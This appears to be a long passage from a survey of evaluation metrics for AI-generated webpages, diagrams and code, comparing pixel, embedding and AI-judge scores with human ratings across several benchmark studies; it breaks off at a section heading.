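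Real pages have less contrast than this, but the problem is well known. *ChatVis* (2025), which describes a system for generating scientific visualizations, warns that slightly misaligned images get poor pixel scores although people find them very similar, and that a multi-scale version of SSIM doesn't allow for shifts either. CLIP similarity should be much more tolerant, because CLIP shrinks this page to 224 pixels, which reduces the shift to 4.5 pixels.

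### Fourteen students and 600 pairs of pages

One would therefore expect pixel metrics to do badly on webpages. In the study by Wan and colleagues, they did best.

MRWeb is a benchmark for pages with working links and real images. It has 300 synthetic pages and 200 simplified copies of real ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tried to reproduce them from screenshots, usually with the help of a list of the page's links and image addresses. Fourteen college students rated how similar the original and generated screenshots looked in a sample of 600 pairs, from "highly dissimilar" to "highly similar". The team adjusted the students' ratings to a common scale before averaging them, to correct for strict and lenient raters.

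The table shows how well each metric agrees with the average ratings. Wan and colleagues also predicted the ratings from each metric's scores using a linear fit, which gives less weight to uncertain ratings, and a nonlinear fit, which allows for a curved relationship. An outlier is a prediction that misses by more than two standard deviations. All correlations are absolute values.

| Metric | Spearman's rho | Correlation, linear fit | Correlation, nonlinear fit | Outliers, linear | Outliers, nonlinear |
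|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.542 | 0.547 | 0.515 | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| NEMD | 0.508 | 0.469 | 0.532 | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| PSNR | 0.451 | 0.323 | 0.434 | 0% | 1.6% |
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.314 | 0.426 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| SSIM | 0.218 | 0.305 | 0.381 | 1.0% | 0% |
| LPIPS | 0.168 | 0.221 | 0.290 | 1.0% | 1.3% |

MAE has the highest rank correlation. With 600 independent pairs, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.48 to 0.60 for MAE and 0.27 to 0.41 for CLIP similarity, so MAE's lead over CLIP is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over NEMD is too small to mean much.

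Wan and colleagues credit SSIM, CLIP and LPIPS with avoiding large misses because they have few outliers, but this is weak evidence that the metrics agree with people. Predictions from a poor metric stay close to the average rating, so they are seldom far off, without being informative. In the linear fit, LPIPS has fewer outliers than MAE but a larger average error (5.70 against 4.10).

MAE agrees with the students less well than they agree with each other. Its rank correlation with the average of many raters is 0.54, while any two students had an average rank correlation of 0.64. The real gap is larger than the difference between these figures, because an average of many raters is easier to predict than one person's ratings. If all 14 students rated every pair, one student would agree with the average of the other 13 at about 0.78, well above MAE's 0.54.

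### Why pixel error may have won

Wan and colleagues point out that web developers often lay a design over the finished page to find pixel differences. That may explain why developers care about pixels, but the raters were students with varying web experience who judged how similar the pages looked.

Colour is a more likely explanation. A wrong background or a missing photo affects a large area, which people notice at once and which raises MAE sharply. SSIM changes little when a flat background is moderately wrong, and PSNR gives this error less weight than MAE does. If the brightness-only reading is right, NEMD, which came second, also mainly measures the overall mix of shades.

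The way the team prepared the images may also have helped MAE agree with raters. When two screenshots differed in size, the team padded them with random noise for every metric except CLIP. Evenly distributed noise differs from a white page by an average of 127.5, so if a generated page is a quarter too short, the padding alone adds about 32 points to MAE. That is roughly half the average MAE for the models' pages in the study. MAE therefore partly measures whether the page has the right length, which raters can easily see.

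A bigger concern is that the correlations pool easy and hard pages, which can inflate them. The easy pages are synthetic and average about 700 tokens of code, while the hard ones are real and average about 114,000. Wan and colleagues don't report separate correlations for the two kinds, so we don't know whether MAE agrees best with people on both.

They do split the pairs into thirds by human rating. The table gives Spearman's rho within each third.

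| Metric | Least similar | Middle | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| NEMD | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| PSNR | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| SSIM | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| LPIPS | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

The pixel metrics' lead comes mostly from poor copies, where CLIP, SSIM and LPIPS are almost unrelated to the ratings. When hardly anything in a copy lines up with the original, SSIM and LPIPS are probably close to their worst values for every pair, while overall colour still varies. Among the best copies, SSIM, LPIPS and CLIP are slightly ahead, although differences of 0.05 between groups of 200 pairs could be due to chance. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones produce more good copies, so MAE's advantage has probably shrunk.

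MAE and CLIP similarity also favour different models. With all four prompts in the study, GPT-4o scores better than Claude on MAE but worse on CLIP similarity. Claude reproduced fewer links and images than GPT-4o but placed them more accurately. Without human ratings for each model, we can't tell which metric agrees with people here.

### What designers' choices depend on

In *CANVAS*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2025) compared SSIM with three other measures on mobile app screens. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rebuilt each screen in Figma, a design program, by calling tools for tasks such as drawing rectangles and inserting text. The team chose one measure for each of three levels of human vision (simple features, patterns and whole objects) and added a fourth that matches individual components.

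The program compares features with SSIM. For patterns, it uses a network trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people would look on each screen, then measures how much the two attention maps overlap. For objects, it uses the captioning model BLIP-2 to describe both screens, then compares the descriptions. A misplaced button might change the attention map but not the caption, while generating a calendar screen as a list would probably change both.

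Design experts compared pairs of attempts at 100 screens, with three judging each pair. After dropping ties, the team had 363 majority choices and used logistic regression to predict them from the difference in score between the two attempts.

| Measure | Weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Captions | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Component matching | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | −0.05 | 0.22 |

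SSIM adds nothing detectable to the other three measures in predicting the choices, though it might still correlate with the choices on its own if it overlaps with the other measures. Together, the four measures predicted 75% of the choices in the test half, with a margin of error of about 6 points. *CANVAS* didn't include MAE or CLIP similarity in this test, so its results can't confirm or contradict the MRWeb ranking. They suggest that measures of attention and meaning capture something that SSIM doesn't.

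Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *1D-Bench*, combine several metrics instead of choosing one. Their benchmark has 204 designs from e-commerce, and the score is

S = 0.5 × image + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × layout

The image part is 80% LPIPS, converted to a similarity with e^(−LPIPS), plus 10% SSIM and 10% pixel similarity. Completeness measures whether each text block and picture from the reference appears in the output, and layout measures how far those elements have moved. LPIPS is the largest component, at 40% of the total score, but half of the score comes from matching elements.

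To check the score, Xu and colleagues took 50 designs and made two damaged versions of each by swapping neighbouring elements, moving elements elsewhere, or changing sizes and distances. Twenty annotators saw the original with both versions and chose the closer one, or said they were uncertain. The team reports that these choices correlate with the difference in score between the two versions.

This supports the composite as a whole but doesn't show which part is responsible. LPIPS had the weakest correlation in the MRWeb study, so the element scores may account for most of the composite's result. Artificial damage is also an easier test than real output, because two versions of the same page differ only in the damage. Models also make other mistakes, such as inventing text or leaving out whole sections.

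### Charts and diagrams

Periasami, Wang and Dhingra (2026), in *Vision2Code*, tested several of the same metrics on charts, geometry, graphs, scientific diagrams, documents and 3D scenes that models had redrawn by writing code. Four people rated 180 pairs of originals and copies from 0 to 5. The results for the three metrics that both studies tested look quite different (Spearman's rho, pooled over all pairs):

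| | Webpages (MRWeb) | Charts and diagrams (Vision2Code) |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| SSIM | 0.22 | −0.02 |

PSNR agrees with people better than CLIP similarity does on webpages, but hardly at all on these images. A chart or diagram often consists of thin lines on a white background, much like the page with the black bars. If the axes are slightly off, few lines overlap, and an almost empty copy can score higher than a good one. Colour and photos, which probably helped the pixel metrics on webpages, matter less here.

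The best image metric in this study was DreamSim, with a rho of 0.73. DreamSim combines several image encoders, including CLIP, and its developers trained it on people's choices of which of two images is more like a third. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer general-purpose encoder, did about as well (0.72) without combining encoders. Both did far better than CLIP (0.46), so some of CLIP's weakness seems to come from the model itself rather than from comparing embeddings. The MRWeb study included neither metric, so an obvious next step would be to test both on its 600 webpage pairs.

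*From Pixel to Coding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the older metrics, reporting that its metrics agree closely with human evaluation. Its benchmark covers 6,194 scientific figures. The visual score is the geometric mean of PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and colour similarity, each on a common scale, so one very bad value pulls the whole score down. The benchmark also lowers a model's scores when the model's code fails to run. People would mark down such failures too, which may explain part of the agreement.

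### Vector drawings

Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) is a language for describing drawings as shapes. In *SVGauge*, Zini, Frigieri and colleagues (2025) had eight language models write SVG code from short descriptions, and 40 people rated how well each drawing fitted its description. LPIPS and DINO similarity compare the drawing with a reference image, while CLIPScore compares it with the description. DINO similarity is the cosine between embeddings from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The table reverses the sign of LPIPS so that higher is better.

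| | Spearman's rho, 8 models | Spearman's rho, single drawings |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| DINO similarity | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| CLIPScore | 0.81 | 0.38 |

LPIPS ranks the models as well as DINO similarity does but is very unreliable for single drawings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two reference-based metrics, because a drawing can fit the description "a red bicycle" without resembling the reference bicycle.

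CLIP agreed better with people after it was adapted to vector drawings. Zini and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of such drawings and kept only the 128 directions in which the embeddings vary most. In a score that also used automatic captions, this raised CLIP's average correlation with the ratings from 0.34 to 0.40. *SVG-Score* (2026) reports that versions of CLIP adapted to SVG agree with people substantially better than existing metrics, which it finds poor at detecting small errors of meaning. Zini and colleagues' adjustment might help with webpages, whose CLIP embeddings also lie close together.

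Some of the better results for CLIP come from easier comparisons. In *RULER* (2026), a CLIP score correlated with human ratings of 900 SVG drawings at a rho of 0.55, but the drawings came from three models of very different ability. A program that predicts how attractive an image is, without using any reference, did slightly better at 0.61.

### Which errors each metric notices

No metric agrees best with people on all of these datasets. LPIPS is perhaps the clearest example. Its correlation with human judgements (rho) was 0.17 on MRWeb's webpages but 0.43 on AI-generated pictures in *CLPIPS* (2026), where a personalized version reached 0.52. Such pictures are closer than webpages to the photographs that LPIPS was built for.

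*A Novel Image Similarity Metric for Scene Composition Structure* (2025) shows that SSIM and LPIPS penalize noise and blur even when everything in the image is still in the right place. It also shows that CLIP similarity hardly changes when an image is rotated by 90 degrees. For webpages, this means that SSIM and LPIPS may penalize a copy whose photos are slightly less sharp, and CLIP similarity may stay high when the layout is badly rearranged.

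Metrics can also disagree about which model is better. *Charts Are Not Images* (2025) tested image models on editing charts from instructions. In one test, Imagen 4 beat GPTImage and InstructPix2Pix on SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, but an AI judge scored it lowest of the three on instruction following, content preservation and image quality. Its CLIP similarity was also the lowest. *IGenBench* (2026) checks generated infographics with questions about their content. Two models there had the same average CLIP similarity, 0.80, although their accuracy differed by more than 55 percentage points. Neither comparison uses human ratings, but an infographic with the wrong facts is a failure even if it closely resembles the reference.

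The webpage pairs that Xu and colleagues made would allow a more precise test, because the damage to each page is known. Researchers could score the pairs with each metric separately and group the results by type of damage. This could show which metrics agree with people about swapped elements and which agree about wrong sizes or spacing.

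## Is a page that matches its reference a good page?

Every metric that compares a page with its original gives the best score to an exact copy. If the original has pale text or a cluttered layout, a page has to reproduce these flaws to get that score. A high score therefore shows that a page closely matches its original, which makes it a good page only if the original was good.

### Copies that people preferred to the originals

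Si and colleagues measured fidelity and quality separately in their Design2Code study. They showed raters 100 original pages next to copies that GPT-4V had made and then revised. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Raters said the copy could replace the original for 49% of the pages. When they had to choose the better-designed page without knowing which was the original, they chose GPT-4V's version in 64% of cases.

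If both questions covered the same 100 pages, at most 49 of the 64 copies preferred to the originals could also replace them. At least 15 copies would then be better designed than the originals but too different to replace them.

With 100 pages, the 95% confidence interval for the 64% runs from about 54% to 73%. Si and colleagues suggest the model has seen many modern websites and applies their design principles automatically. The team also removed scripts and outside files from the originals and replaced every picture and video with a placeholder, which may also have helped GPT-4V. The original designers planned their layouts around pictures that the raters never saw, while GPT-4V worked from a screenshot that already contained the placeholders. The 64% therefore probably overstates how often people would prefer GPT-4V's design to the live site.

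### When an improvement counts as an error

Suppose a program returned an exact copy of each of these 100 originals. Each copy would score at least as well as GPT-4V's page on CLIP similarity, Block-Match and pixel error. But the raters preferred GPT-4V's design to the original in 64 cases, so a metric that always ranked the exact copy higher would match their judgement of design at most 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It would still correctly identify the page closer to the original every time.

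Similarity metrics can also fail to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose a page has grey text with a brightness of 150 on a white background, a contrast ratio of about 3 to 1. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the usual standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, set a minimum of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. Darkening the text to 110 raises the contrast to about 5 to 1, while fading it to 190 lowers the contrast to less than 2 to 1. Both changes shift the text by 40 levels, so they produce the same mean absolute error and PSNR.

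Treating every change from the reference as an error is right when a client has approved a design and wants a developer to build it. The client may have chosen the colours to match a brand, so a developer who changes them has made a mistake even if most people like the result. But many different pages could satisfy an open request such as "a homepage for a bakery", so a page can differ from the reference without being wrong.

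Some tasks fall between these two cases. *WebAccessVL* (2026) describes a model that repairs accessibility problems in existing pages, for example by increasing the contrast of text. The owner of such a page wants the problems fixed and everything else left alone. The study therefore reports the number of remaining violations separately from visual similarity to the original page, which would be highest if the model changed nothing.

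### Image-text scores for open requests

CLIPScore can score a page made from an open request, which has no reference page, because it needs only a screenshot and the text of the request. The table shows how well CLIPScore agreed with human judgements of photo captions in tests by Hessel and colleagues, measured as Kendall's tau multiplied by 100. BLEU-4, the standard version of BLEU, compared each caption with four or five human-written captions of the same photo, while CLIPScore used none.

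| Dataset | Human judgements | CLIPScore | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-CF | 145,000 yes-or-no answers from crowd workers | 34.4 | 16.9 |
| Flickr8K-Expert | 17,000 expert grades from 1 to 4 | 51.2 | 30.8 |
| Composite | 12,000 grades | 53.8 | 30.6 |

CLIPScore clearly agrees with people better than BLEU does on these captions. Its advantage depends on the comparison, though. On another dataset, Pascal-50S, it chose the caption that people preferred in 99.3% of pairs in which one of two human-written captions was wrong. When both were correct, it managed only 56.5%, less than BLEU's 60.4%. (The raters saw another caption instead of the photo, which may have favoured BLEU.)

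Choosing between two generated bakery homepages is similar to choosing between two correct captions. Both pages will usually show bread, prices and opening hours, and the user wants to know which is better. CLIPScore's results on photos give little reason to expect it to pick the better page.

### Retraining CLIP to judge design

Wu, Peng and colleagues retrained CLIP on damaged webpages so that its score would reflect a page's quality as well as its match with a description. The resulting model, UIClip, compares a screenshot with text containing "well-designed" and a description of the page.

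The team started from nearly 300,000 webpages and added up to three kinds of fault at a time, which gave 2.3 million examples. Each caption described the page, labelled it as good or poor design and listed the faults. CLIP's usual training draws random batches, which rarely contain both a page and its damaged copy, so the network can match most captions by topic alone. The team therefore added a second loss that compares the two directly:

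loss = −ln(e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b))

Here a is the similarity between the original screenshot and the "well-designed" text, and b is the similarity between the damaged screenshot and the same text. The loss is small only when a is well above b.

Twelve designers, recruited at a university, also compared screens that served similar purposes, such as two login screens. Some screens came from real apps and others from a language model. On these pairs, the best version of UIClip chose the screen the designers preferred about 63% of the time, well below its overall accuracy of 75.1%. The designers often disagreed with each other. On ten pairs that all of them rated, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37, which means that two designers would agree about 68% of the time if their choices split evenly. UIClip may therefore predict a designer's choice nearly as well as another designer would, although ten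 pairs is a very small sample.

UIClip did better on AI-generated screens (46 of 68 pairs, or 67.65%) than on real apps (77 of 133, or 57.89%), and the result for real apps could be chance. Wu, Peng and colleagues point out that many of the generated screens had obvious defects, while professionals had designed many of the real ones, so the remaining differences were mostly matters of taste. Today's models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their pages are probably closer to the harder case of real apps. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.3% on the same test for a newer model trained on people's answers, but this is also an overall figure.

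The UIClip version trained with both losses was the best at recognising good design, but it was worse than unmodified CLIP at telling whether a page was what the user had asked for. In the team's test, each version ranked screenshots against a description and scored 1 if the right one came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. On the designers' screens, unmodified CLIP averaged 0.25. Training on the damaged pages with the usual loss raised this to 0.39, but adding the second loss lowered it to 0.10. Separate scores for quality and fit would probably work better for open requests.

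### What people care about in a whole website

For *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a partner company which aspects of a website matter most. The benchmark has 1,572 real user requests and scores the resulting sites with 24 metrics, grouped into nine aspects. The employees ranked the aspects and then the metrics within each one, and the team used these rankings to weight the scores. Of 899 responses, the team kept only the 141 that took more than two minutes.

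The team turned the rankings into weights with a Borda count, which gives points for each position and adds them up. The published weights fit a scheme with eight points for first place and none for last, so we can work out the average ranks from them. "Alignment" means the site has the functions, content or look the user asked for.

| Aspect | Weight | Average rank (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Functional alignment | 13.8% | 4.0 |
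| Content alignment | 12.5% | 4.5 |
| Content quality | 12.1% | 4.6 |
| Code quality | 12.0% | 4.7 |
| Performance | 11.5% | 4.9 |
| Accessibility | 9.9% | 5.4 |
| Visual alignment | 9.7% | 5.5 |
| Maintainability | 9.6% | 5.5 |
| Visual quality | 9.0% | 5.8 |

The two visual aspects together get less than a fifth of the weight, and visual quality comes last. However, random rankings would give each aspect about 11%, so the weights mainly suggest that people disagreed. Job role seems to explain some of the disagreement. Designers gave visual quality 20.8%, but there were only two of them, compared with 39 operations staff and 22 legal staff.

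The participants also ranked criteria without looking at any websites. Someone may sincerely say that functions matter more than looks and still choose the prettier of two sites, so the weights don't show whether the benchmark's total score would predict which site people would choose.

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) had experts compare finished sites instead. Ten commercial tools each built a site for each of 30 written briefs, and 194 designers, developers, researchers and other professionals compared the sites in pairs, casting 4,075 votes. They had to view both pages in full before answering "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They didn't know which tools had made the sites and couldn't choose a tie.

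Orchids won 67.5% of its comparisons, followed by Figma Make with 57.1% and Lovable with 54.8%. Replit came last with 38.9%. The study's 95% intervals for the ratings of the top two tools overlap. Figma Make was also at a disadvantage because the team had to shorten its briefs to fit a 500-character limit. The differences between the middle tools are too small to rank them.

*UI-Bench* doesn't use CLIP-based scores because other studies had found that these can contradict people's aesthetic preferences. Without such scores for its 300 sites, it doesn't show how well CLIPScore would have ranked the ten tools.

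In principle, the client question covers more than looks, but Jung and colleagues intended the benchmark to measure visual design and left out loading time, accessibility and code quality. They noticed that the best tools also produced more working controls and fewer broken states. The experts gave no reasons for their votes, so we can't tell how much these differences influenced them. The team gave each tool up to two attempts per brief, with repairs if a page failed to display, so the ranking is weak evidence of the tools' reliability.

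### Faults that don't appear in a screenshot

A screenshot shows that a page has a button but not whether the button works. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) tested 1,410 generated web applications for exploring scientific topics. Some looked complete, but none of their several controls had any measurable effect. Others looked much plainer but responded far better.

The Design2Code benchmark can't detect such faults. Si and colleagues removed the links and scripts from the original pages and told the models that they didn't need to write code for interaction. The raters also saw only screenshots when they judged whether two pages could serve the same functions, so the 49% means that the pages looked as if they could.

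Accessibility faults can be just as invisible. *AccessGuru* (2025), which describes a system for repairing them, explains that assistive technologies rely on information in a page's HTML. A developer can make a button with the `button` tag or style a general-purpose `div` box to look identical. Without extra code, a screen reader won't announce the `div` as a button, and someone using only a keyboard can't reach it. Both pages would get the same CLIP similarity and pixel error.

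Generated sites often have accessibility faults. The review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek built online clothing shops. ChatGPT's pages had 140 errors, 54% of the total, so DeepSeek's had about 119. In another study, sites made with the website builder Wix always had text descriptions of images but still averaged 33.6 errors. These counts don't show how serious the errors were. One unlabelled payment button, which can stop a blind customer from buying anything, may matter more than ten slightly pale captions.

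### Does working behaviour change people's preferences?

The most direct test would be to show people screenshots of two sites, then let them use both, and count how often they change their minds about which is better. The studies below all let people use or run the sites before voting, so their evidence is only indirect.

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform where people compare two models' code after running it. In one example, both models wrote plausible code for a photo gallery, but only one gallery worked well when it ran. This shows why people should see the result and not just the code. A screenshot might have been enough here, though, since the better gallery also looked better.

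In *From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025), 205 people used applications that Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio had built from the same requests. When they rated each application on its own, Firebase got the lowest score for ease of use, 3.68 out of 5. When they then compared two applications side by side, Firebase won most often on ease of use, with 42.5% against 31.7% for Bolt and 26.0% for Replit. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that weaknesses emerge only with realistic use. But people had already used the applications before giving the first ratings, so the reversal may have more to do with the side-by-side comparison. The comparisons also left out about a quarter of the 288 applications, which never appeared on the raters' screens, a failure that would matter more to a user than design.

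Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study, *Interaction-as-a-Judge*. They collected 6,858 votes from people who had asked two anonymous models for the same website and spent between one and ten minutes using the results. They then tested how well an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, could predict the votes from different kinds of evidence. It was right 65.6% of the time with the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot as well, and 69.1% when it also received a record of another AI model clicking and typing its way through each site.

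The sites' behaviour therefore contained some information about people's preferences that the model hadn't got from the code and screenshot. The gain of 1.5 percentage points is small, but it doesn't measure how much people care about behaviour. The record covered only 30 actions per site, which could easily miss the feature that decided someone's vote, and the model may not have used the record well. A second model, GPT 5.6 Luna, predicted the votes no better with the record than without it.

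## Do AI judges agree with people better than similarity scores do?

An AI judge is a language model that researchers ask to rate or compare outputs. For webpages, the model also accepts images. Chi and colleagues, for example, had Gemini 3 Flash predict people's votes on websites. A judge can work without a reference, and it can penalize a missing function call more than a missing comma. On code, good judges usually agree with people better than BLEU does, though not always better than other text metrics. On webpages, they probably agree with people better than CLIP similarity does, but hardly any studies have tested both on the same human ratings.

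### How a judge produces a score

ICE-Score, a 2023 judge for code, uses the simplest method, which is to prompt a model to rate a snippet on a single quality, such as functional correctness from 0 to 4. Zhou, Kim and colleagues reproduce the prompt, which lists the steps (read the problem, compare the code with it, assign a score) and then gives the problem, the code and, optionally, a reference solution. The model reads the code but doesn't run it.

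A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. Their order can change the answer, so Wang and colleagues ask about every pair twice, once in each order. A cautious researcher counts a win only if both answers agree and otherwise records a tie.

Some methods combine many answers from the AI judge. G-Eval has the model write its own evaluation steps, then turns up the model's randomness, collects 20 scores and averages them. BatchEval shows the model ten outputs of varied quality at a time so that it can score them relative to one another. It repeats this for five rounds.

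To test UI2Code^N, their model for writing webpages, Yang and colleagues show OpenAI's o4-mini screenshots of the original page and the copy and ask for a similarity score from 0 to 100 with a short justification. They count a copy as correct if it scores at least 80, and a model's "accuracy" is the share of its copies that are correct.

A pass mark like this exaggerates some differences and hides others. Copies that score 20 and 79 both fail, but one that scores 80 passes. On the Design2Code pages, GPT-5 has an accuracy of 89.7% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, 41.9%, although their CLIP similarities are only 3.8 points apart (81.6 and 77.8). Yang and colleagues see the wider gap as an advantage of the judge. But if each model's judge scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, a 12-point difference in average score could produce this 48-point difference in accuracy. The judge and CLIP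 similarity rank the study's six models in the same order, apart from one tie on CLIP similarity.

The team also compared the judge's scores with people's ratings of UI2Code^N's copies of 80 difficult pages. Three annotators rated each copy from 0 to 5, and an average of at least 4 counted as good. The judge's verdict matched theirs for 82.3% of the copies. However, the published figures imply that about 75% of the copies were good, so a judge that passed every copy would have been right that often. They also imply that the judge passed about two thirds of the copies that people rated below 4. It rarely rejected a good copy, but an accuracy score based on its pass mark probably counts many mediocre copies as successes.

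### Judges and text metrics on the same code

Zhou, Kim and colleagues tested AI judges and text metrics on the human grades that Evtikhiev and colleagues had collected for one-line Python answers (CoNaLa) and code for Hearthstone cards. They also used 189 bug fixes that automatic repair tools had produced and developers had graded for correctness. The table gives Kendall's tau between each method's scores and the human grades.

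| | CoNaLa | Hearthstone | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| ChrF++ | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Judge, one-sentence prompt | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| ICE-Score | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Panel of six prompts | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Panel, best prompts selected | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Every AI judge agrees with people better than BLEU does on all three datasets, but the results against the best text metric are mixed. ICE-Score is well ahead on CoNaLa and slightly ahead on bug fixes, but on Hearthstone it is clearly behind METEOR, which takes almost no compute to run.

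The panel, called SWE-Judge, is the team's own method and uses one model, GPT-4o mini, to assess the code in several ways. With two of the prompts, the model rates the code directly, once with the reference and once without it. With the others, it rechecks its first rating, decides whether the code is equivalent to the reference, writes tests and works out whether the code would pass them, or checks the code against the reference's essential properties. SWE-Judge then averages the scores. For the result in the last row of the table, the team first tried all 57 combinations of two or more prompts on ten graded examples from each dataset and kept the best one.

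On bug fixes, this selection raised tau from 0.61 to 0.78, a surprisingly large gain from ten examples. A different ten might well have led to a weaker combination. The panel also had an advantage over BLEU and METEOR because it was selected using the human grades, and those metrics were not tuned on them.

The panel agreed with individual graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On CoNaLa, its average kappa with a grader was 0.24, compared with 0.26 between two graders. On Hearthstone, the averages were 0.35 and 0.31. The panel is therefore about as good as one more grader, but these kappas are low, which means that graders often differ on this task.

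Wang and colleagues compared how well AI judges and text metrics agreed with experts' grades of code from 12 open models. The judges saw the task and the output but not the reference that the text metrics needed. The table gives each method's Spearman's rho with the experts' average grade.

| | Translation | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| METEOR | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 0.71 | 0.55 |
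| GPT-4o with G-Eval | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with BatchEval | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, one rating | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, one rating | 0.33 | 0.16 |

For translation between programming languages, GPT-4o agrees with the experts far better than any text metric does. The references often solve the problem differently from the generated code, but this doesn't affect the judges' scores because they never see the references. For code written from descriptions, the large judges are roughly level with BLEU and METEOR. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges didn't understand the projects' own helper functions well enough. With 150 outputs per task, differences of a few hundredths are too small to be meaningful.

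The choice of model affects agreement with people much more than the method of asking. Averaging twenty answers or using five rounds of batches changed GPT-4o's correlation with human judgements by at most 0.06, while replacing GPT-4o with the small DeepSeek model cut the correlation by more than half.

Judges are also weak on hard problems. When Zhou, Kim and colleagues compared scores with test results instead of human grades, GPT-4o mini with the one-sentence prompt had an average correlation of 0.62 on simple Python exercises but only 0.14 on competition problems, slightly below CodeBLEU's 0.16. A model that can't solve a problem will probably struggle to tell whether someone else's solution works. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had eight models judge the correctness of nearly 2,700 Java and Python functions, and even the best, GPT-4-turbo,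 was often wrong. Current models are far stronger and should make fewer mistakes on the same code, but people now ask models to write harder code.

### Long pages and product pages

*LongWebBench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 490 real webpages, each more than three screens tall. GPT-4o compared generated copies with the original pages and scored five aspects from 0 to 10. Three annotators rated 100 of the copies on the same scale. The table gives Pearson's r between the automatic scores and the annotators' average.

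| Aspect | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Page length and scale | 0.92 |
| Overall layout | 0.77 |
| Order and hierarchy of sections | 0.74 |
| Density of information | 0.68 |
| Visual style | 0.60 |
| Overall score | 0.83 |

The overall figure is close to what a person would achieve. Scores from pairs of annotators correlated at about 0.81 on average, so a fourth annotator's scores should correlate with the average of the first three at about 0.86.

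The judge agrees with people most on page length, which a program could measure exactly without AI. It agrees least on visual style, which covers details such as fonts, colours and spacing. Zhao and colleagues point out that screenshots don't include the designer's font names or colour codes, which is at most part of the explanation, because the annotators worked from screenshots too. A page ten screens tall may also have to shrink a lot before the judge processes it, which would blur these details. People may also disagree more about style than about length. The style score is 20% image-embedding similarity, in a mixture the team chose for its agreement with people, so the 0.60 doesn't measure the judge alone.

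In *ProductWebGen* (Liu, Kou and colleagues, 2026), models receive a product photo and instructions, and must create a shop page with several matching pictures. Twenty website design experts rated 100 samples each, and the paper reports how well they agreed with each other and with the AI judges, measured by Pearson's r.

| | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | 0.72 | 0.73 |
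| Appeal of the content | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Following the page instructions | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Following the picture instructions | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The results don't show that the judge rates content better than an expert does. The study had 100 samples for each of the four qualities, so if the experts' work was spread evenly, each sample got five ratings. An average of five ratings is easier to predict than one person's rating. If the team compared the judge with such averages, the fair comparison is with a sixth expert, who would be expected to reach about 0.82 for design quality and 0.85 for content against the same averages. By that standard, the judge is still slightly ahead on content but clearly behind on design. Content may be easier to judge because the judge can look for specific items, such as customer reviews and details of after-sales service.

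The samples also came from models of very different ability. Some pages had rendering errors or overlapping images, which both experts and AI judges can easily spot.

### Judges and image similarity on webpages

Neither *LongWebBench* nor *ProductWebGen* reports how well CLIP similarity predicts the same ratings, so their results can't show that AI judges are better. Xiong and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, in a study of models that repeatedly revise their own pages. GPT-5.2 rated each version on five aspects, and the team inspected 60 pairs of consecutive versions. The ratings moved in the same direction as the team's own judgement in 47 pairs (78%). On 40 other pairs, SigLIP 2 similarity moved in the right direction in 23 (57.5%).

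The gap of about 21 points is just over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but the two sets of pairs may not be equally hard. The 40 pairs all had clear changes in some aspect. If the team used the judge's ratings to find them, the selection would have favoured pairs where the judge had detected a change. Scoring both methods on all 100 pairs would settle this with little extra work.

The training experiment by Yang and colleagues is indirect evidence for judges, because a judge's ratings improved their model and CLIP similarity made it worse. People also compared the finished model, UI2Code^N, with four rivals on the 80 difficult pages. The judge's comparisons ranked the four rivals in the same order as people's did, though a random order would match one time in 24. The judge's comparisons gave UI2Code^N a lead of only 1.2 percentage points over Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured as wins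 minus losses, while people's gave it a lead of 17.4 points.

### Why correlations from different datasets can't be ranked

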